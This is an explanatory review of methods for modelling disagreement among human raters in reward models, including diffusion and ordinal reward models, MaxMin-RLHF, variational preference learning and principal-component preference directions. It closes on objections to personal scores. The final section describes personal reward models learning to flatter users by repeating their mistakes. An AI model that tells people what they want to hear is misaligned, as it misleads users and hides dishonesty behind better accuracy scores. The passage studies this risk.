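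Wang and colleagues also compared the model's scores with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, its predicted distribution was closer to the actual ratings (a distance of 0.80) than the average distribution for the whole dataset was (1.03). For correctness, it was closer by one measure but slightly further away by two others. The model produced separate clusters for 63% of responses with both high and low helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of those on which ratings differed by at most one point. The clusters therefore carry some information about disagreement, but using them to detect it would produce many false positives. The test didn't include a mean-and-variance or ordinal model, so it doesn't show that a diffusion model is needed.

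A second version learned from 273,000 preference pairs, using artificial scores one point apart for the preferred and rejected responses. These scores are a doubtful source of information about disagreement, because a mediocre response that everyone rates in the middle will win about half its comparisons, and so will one that half of people love and half hate. Training on the artificial scores alone would give both responses the same two-peaked score distribution.

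On two benchmarks reported for both methods, the main diffusion model scored 62.5 for predicting human preferences and 63.8 for recognising correct answers. A 7-billion-parameter ordinal model scored 61.1 and 61.3. The two models used different training data and base models, so these small differences don't show which method is better. The ordinal model is simpler to train from preference pairs, but there is better evidence that the diffusion model's distributions resemble human ratings.

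Some evidence from generated text also supports the diffusion model. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, a policy trained with the diffusion model scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained with two single-score models. On Arena-Hard v2, a harder benchmark, the scores were 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0. These gains are small, and both benchmarks test general quality. Averaging the 32 scores, the usual way to turn them into one reward, makes the reward more precise but removes the information about disagreement.

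### Separate scores for groups

A spread of scores can show that a summary divides readers, but not that one group wants detail and another wants brevity. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) uses a separate reward model for each group, then trains one policy for everyone. The policy maximises

lowest average reward among the groups − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The rule follows an egalitarian principle from social choice theory, that society should do its best for whoever is worst off. Suppose 80% of people score detailed answers 1 and brief ones 0, while the other 20% do the opposite. Ignoring the KL penalty, a policy that maximises the average reward always writes detailed answers. A max-min policy writes each kind half the time, so both groups average 0.5. If both groups would score a medium-length answer 0.7, the max-min policy always writes medium-length answers.

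The example compares the two groups' scores, but preference pairs can't support that comparison. The scores have no absolute meaning, so adding one point to all the majority's scores would fit its labels just as well. The minority would then look worse off whatever the policy wrote, so the policy would always write brief answers. If the minority's scores instead ran from 0 to 2, the policy would write brief answers only a third of the time. A developer has to put the groups' scores on a common scale before finding the worst-served group, and choosing that scale means judging how much each group's dissatisfaction counts.

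*MPO* (2025), a paper on combining policies for different preferences, describes the main alternative, in which the developer gives each reward function a weight and maximises the weighted sum. This also requires the reward functions to share a common scale. If the weights equal the groups' sizes, the weighted sum favours the majority in the example above. The max-min rule ignores size, so a very small group can determine what everyone reads. If the members of that group share a mistake rather than a taste, for example if they all fail to notice invented details, the policy would write worse text to please them.

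MaxMin-RLHF needs either labels sorted by group or a way to infer the groups from people's choices. According to Zhang and colleagues, research on such objectives has relied on simulated disagreement, in which researchers decide what each group likes and how large it is. Those experiments can show that the objective protects a known minority, but not whether a developer could find the right groups among real annotators.

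### Personal scores

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a few of a user's choices to infer what they want. One network turns the choices into a short list of numbers that describes the user. A reward model then scores each response from its text, the prompt and those numbers. Both networks learn together from many users' preference pairs, with a penalty that keeps each user's description close to a typical user's unless their choices support a different one.

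A simpler version with two fixed types of user shows how much data this might take. Suppose half of users like detail and half like brevity, and each picks the kind they like 90% of the time. If a user's first three choices all favor detail, the chance that the user likes detail is 99.9%. If users pick what they like only 60% of the time, the chance after the same three choices is 77%. The method therefore needs more choices from people with weak preferences. It also needs all of a user's labels to share an identifier. Zhang and colleagues also list this method among those tested on simulated disagreement.

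Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start from ordinary preference pairs without user identifiers. A language model represents each response as a list of numbers, and a reward model's last layer multiplies those numbers by weights to get a score. Luo and colleagues subtract the rejected response's numbers from the preferred one's in each of 550,000 pairs. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction can act as a separate reward model.

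To adapt to a new user, the method tests each direction on a small set of that person's choices and gives more weight to those with a lower loss:

weight of direction i = exp(−loss of i) / sum of exp(−loss) over all directions

Some directions matched recognisable qualities. With a 2-billion-parameter model, the best direction for humour picked the funnier response 96% of the time, and the best for user-friendliness picked the more user-friendly response 80% of the time. A reward model with a single score managed 69% and 51%. Luo and colleagues chose the best of 100 directions for each quality after seeing the test results, which exaggerates the gains. With roughly 80 test examples for a quality, the best of 100 random guessers would score about 64%, so luck alone doesn't explain the 96% and 80% results.

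They also report that the combined directions adapted to users' preferences better than a single score or an earlier method based on several reward models. This is evidence about predicting preferences, not about generated text. The directions describe how preferred and rejected texts differ, which isn't necessarily what people disagree about. A direction for humour could come from one dataset whose annotators all preferred jokes.

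### Who the annotators are

A developer can also keep more of the disagreement by changing whose ratings go into the training data and how they are combined, without changing the reward model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on ratings from different demographic groups. They compared the models' emotional awareness and toxicity, and found that who rated the data affected how the models behaved.

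They also compared five ways to handle disagreement: keeping every rating, averaging the ratings, taking the majority's choice, picking one rating at random, and using only items on which everyone agreed. All five reduced toxicity compared with a model without fine-tuning. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity score the most, by 0.242, followed by averaging, which reduced it by 0.229. Ratings on a five-point scale also worked significantly better than a choice between two options.

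Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information, and that majority votes and consensus filters suppress minority views. The best two methods performed similarly, even though one of them, averaging, also hides who gave which rating. This suggests that most of the benefit came from not discarding ratings. Filtering for consensus also leaves fewer examples, which could weaken training even if the dissenting ratings were only noise. Lower toxicity is a single goal, so achieving it doesn't show that the models gave people with different values answers that each would accept.

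### Better predictions and better text

| Method | Data needed | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Original distributional preference learning | Ordinary pairs | Scores for existing responses |
| Mean-and-variance model with graded labels | Several graded judgements per pair | Detection of divided pairs |
| Anchor-guided model | Vote shares and two quality labels per response | Benchmark accuracy and a policy's gold scores |
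| Ordinal model | Ordinary pairs, optional quality labels | Benchmark accuracy and calibration |
| Diffusion model | Numerical ratings, or pairs with artificial scores | Match with human ratings, and a policy's benchmark scores |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Reward models for each group | Results with simulated groups |
| Variational preference learning | Several choices from each user | Results with simulated users |
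| Preference directions | Ordinary pairs and a small set of choices from each new user | Accuracy on different qualities and users |
| Keeping every rating | Several ratings per item | Toxicity of a trained model |

Among the experiments with real annotators' labels, only those on the anchor-guided model, the diffusion model and the handling of ratings measured an improvement in generated text. All three judged the text by the same standard for all readers. A policy could do better on such a test because its reward model makes fewer errors, even if it still wrote only what the majority wanted. To find out whether readers who disagree benefit, researchers would need to have people with different preferences rate the same policy's text and report each group's ratings separately.

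### What a policy can do about disagreement

Knowing that a response is contested doesn't determine what a policy should write instead. One option is to discourage contested responses by ranking every response on a low percentile of its scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for a vivid poem, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a bland one. The 1st percentile is −1.33 for the vivid poem and −1.16 for the bland one, so the policy would learn to write the bland one although people like it less on average. That much caution makes sense for instructions that could injure someone, where a bad answer does far more harm than a good one does good, but it would make creative writing duller.

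A clarifying question suits requests with more than one reading, such as the prompt to act as a PostgreSQL server. If the policy's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L, and answering a question costs them c, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × L > c

With an 80–20 split, a clarifying question should inconvenience the user less than a fifth as much as a wrong answer would. This will often be true before a long report but rarely before a one-line reply. The reward model also has to detect that the request is unclear, because a dispute over tone could equally produce a wide spread. Developers who evaluate the policy with an AI judge may see its score fall, since the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested preferred answers over clarifying questions.

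Sometimes one response can cover several answers. Chua and colleagues give the example of Malaysia's independence, which people may date to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A single sentence can explain both dates, but a reward model that favours "1957" would teach the policy to leave out 1963. Soft Preference Learning would give some readers one date and some the other. A combined answer doesn't suit disagreements about length, since a response can't be both long and short.

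Adapting to the user is the most direct solution for lasting differences in taste. A person who always chooses short answers could get them without affecting anyone else. None of these options is right when the disagreement comes from mistakes. If 40% of annotators believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, the policy should not offer Sydney as an alternative or adapt to users who prefer that answer.

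### Objections to personal and group scores

Some annotators give different answers when they see the same question again, so their labels may not record a preference that a model could learn. This is a particular problem for personal scores, which rely on very little data. A user who picks at random between detailed and brief answers has a one in four chance of making the same choice all three times. The model with two types would then assign 99.9% probability to a taste that the user doesn't have. A developer can check whether the inferred taste predicts the user's later choices, and use the shared score if it doesn't. The objection is therefore strong against personalising after a few clicks, but weaker when someone has made the same choice consistently for months.

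Modeling preferences by group raises a different problem, because people with the same background often disagree. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49% supported privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous peoples) and 48% supported equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A reward model that assigned each group its majority view would misrepresent more than a quarter of the Malay respondents and about a third of those from East Malaysia. Chua and colleagues warn against assuming that a group has fixed preferences.

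Grouping people by their choices avoids demographic stereotypes, but the developer still has to decide how many groups to use. With max-min training, this decision can change the generated text, because splitting a satisfied group in two may reveal a dissatisfied subgroup, which then becomes the worst-served group.

The most serious concern about personal scores is flattery. Ordinary reward models already sometimes give higher scores to responses that agree with a user's mistake, and a personal one could learn which mistakes each user likes to hear repeated. Its predictions would become more accurate as the policy became less honest, so the usual accuracy tests would show an improvement. A safer design would let personal scores affect length, format and tone, and use a shared score that no user can change for factual accuracy and safety. The preference directions of Luo and colleagues might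 make this easier, because a developer could exclude any direction that rewards agreement. This division works less well for politics and religion, where people disagree about which claims are matters of fact. On those topics, explaining the main positions is less risky than guessing which one the user holds.
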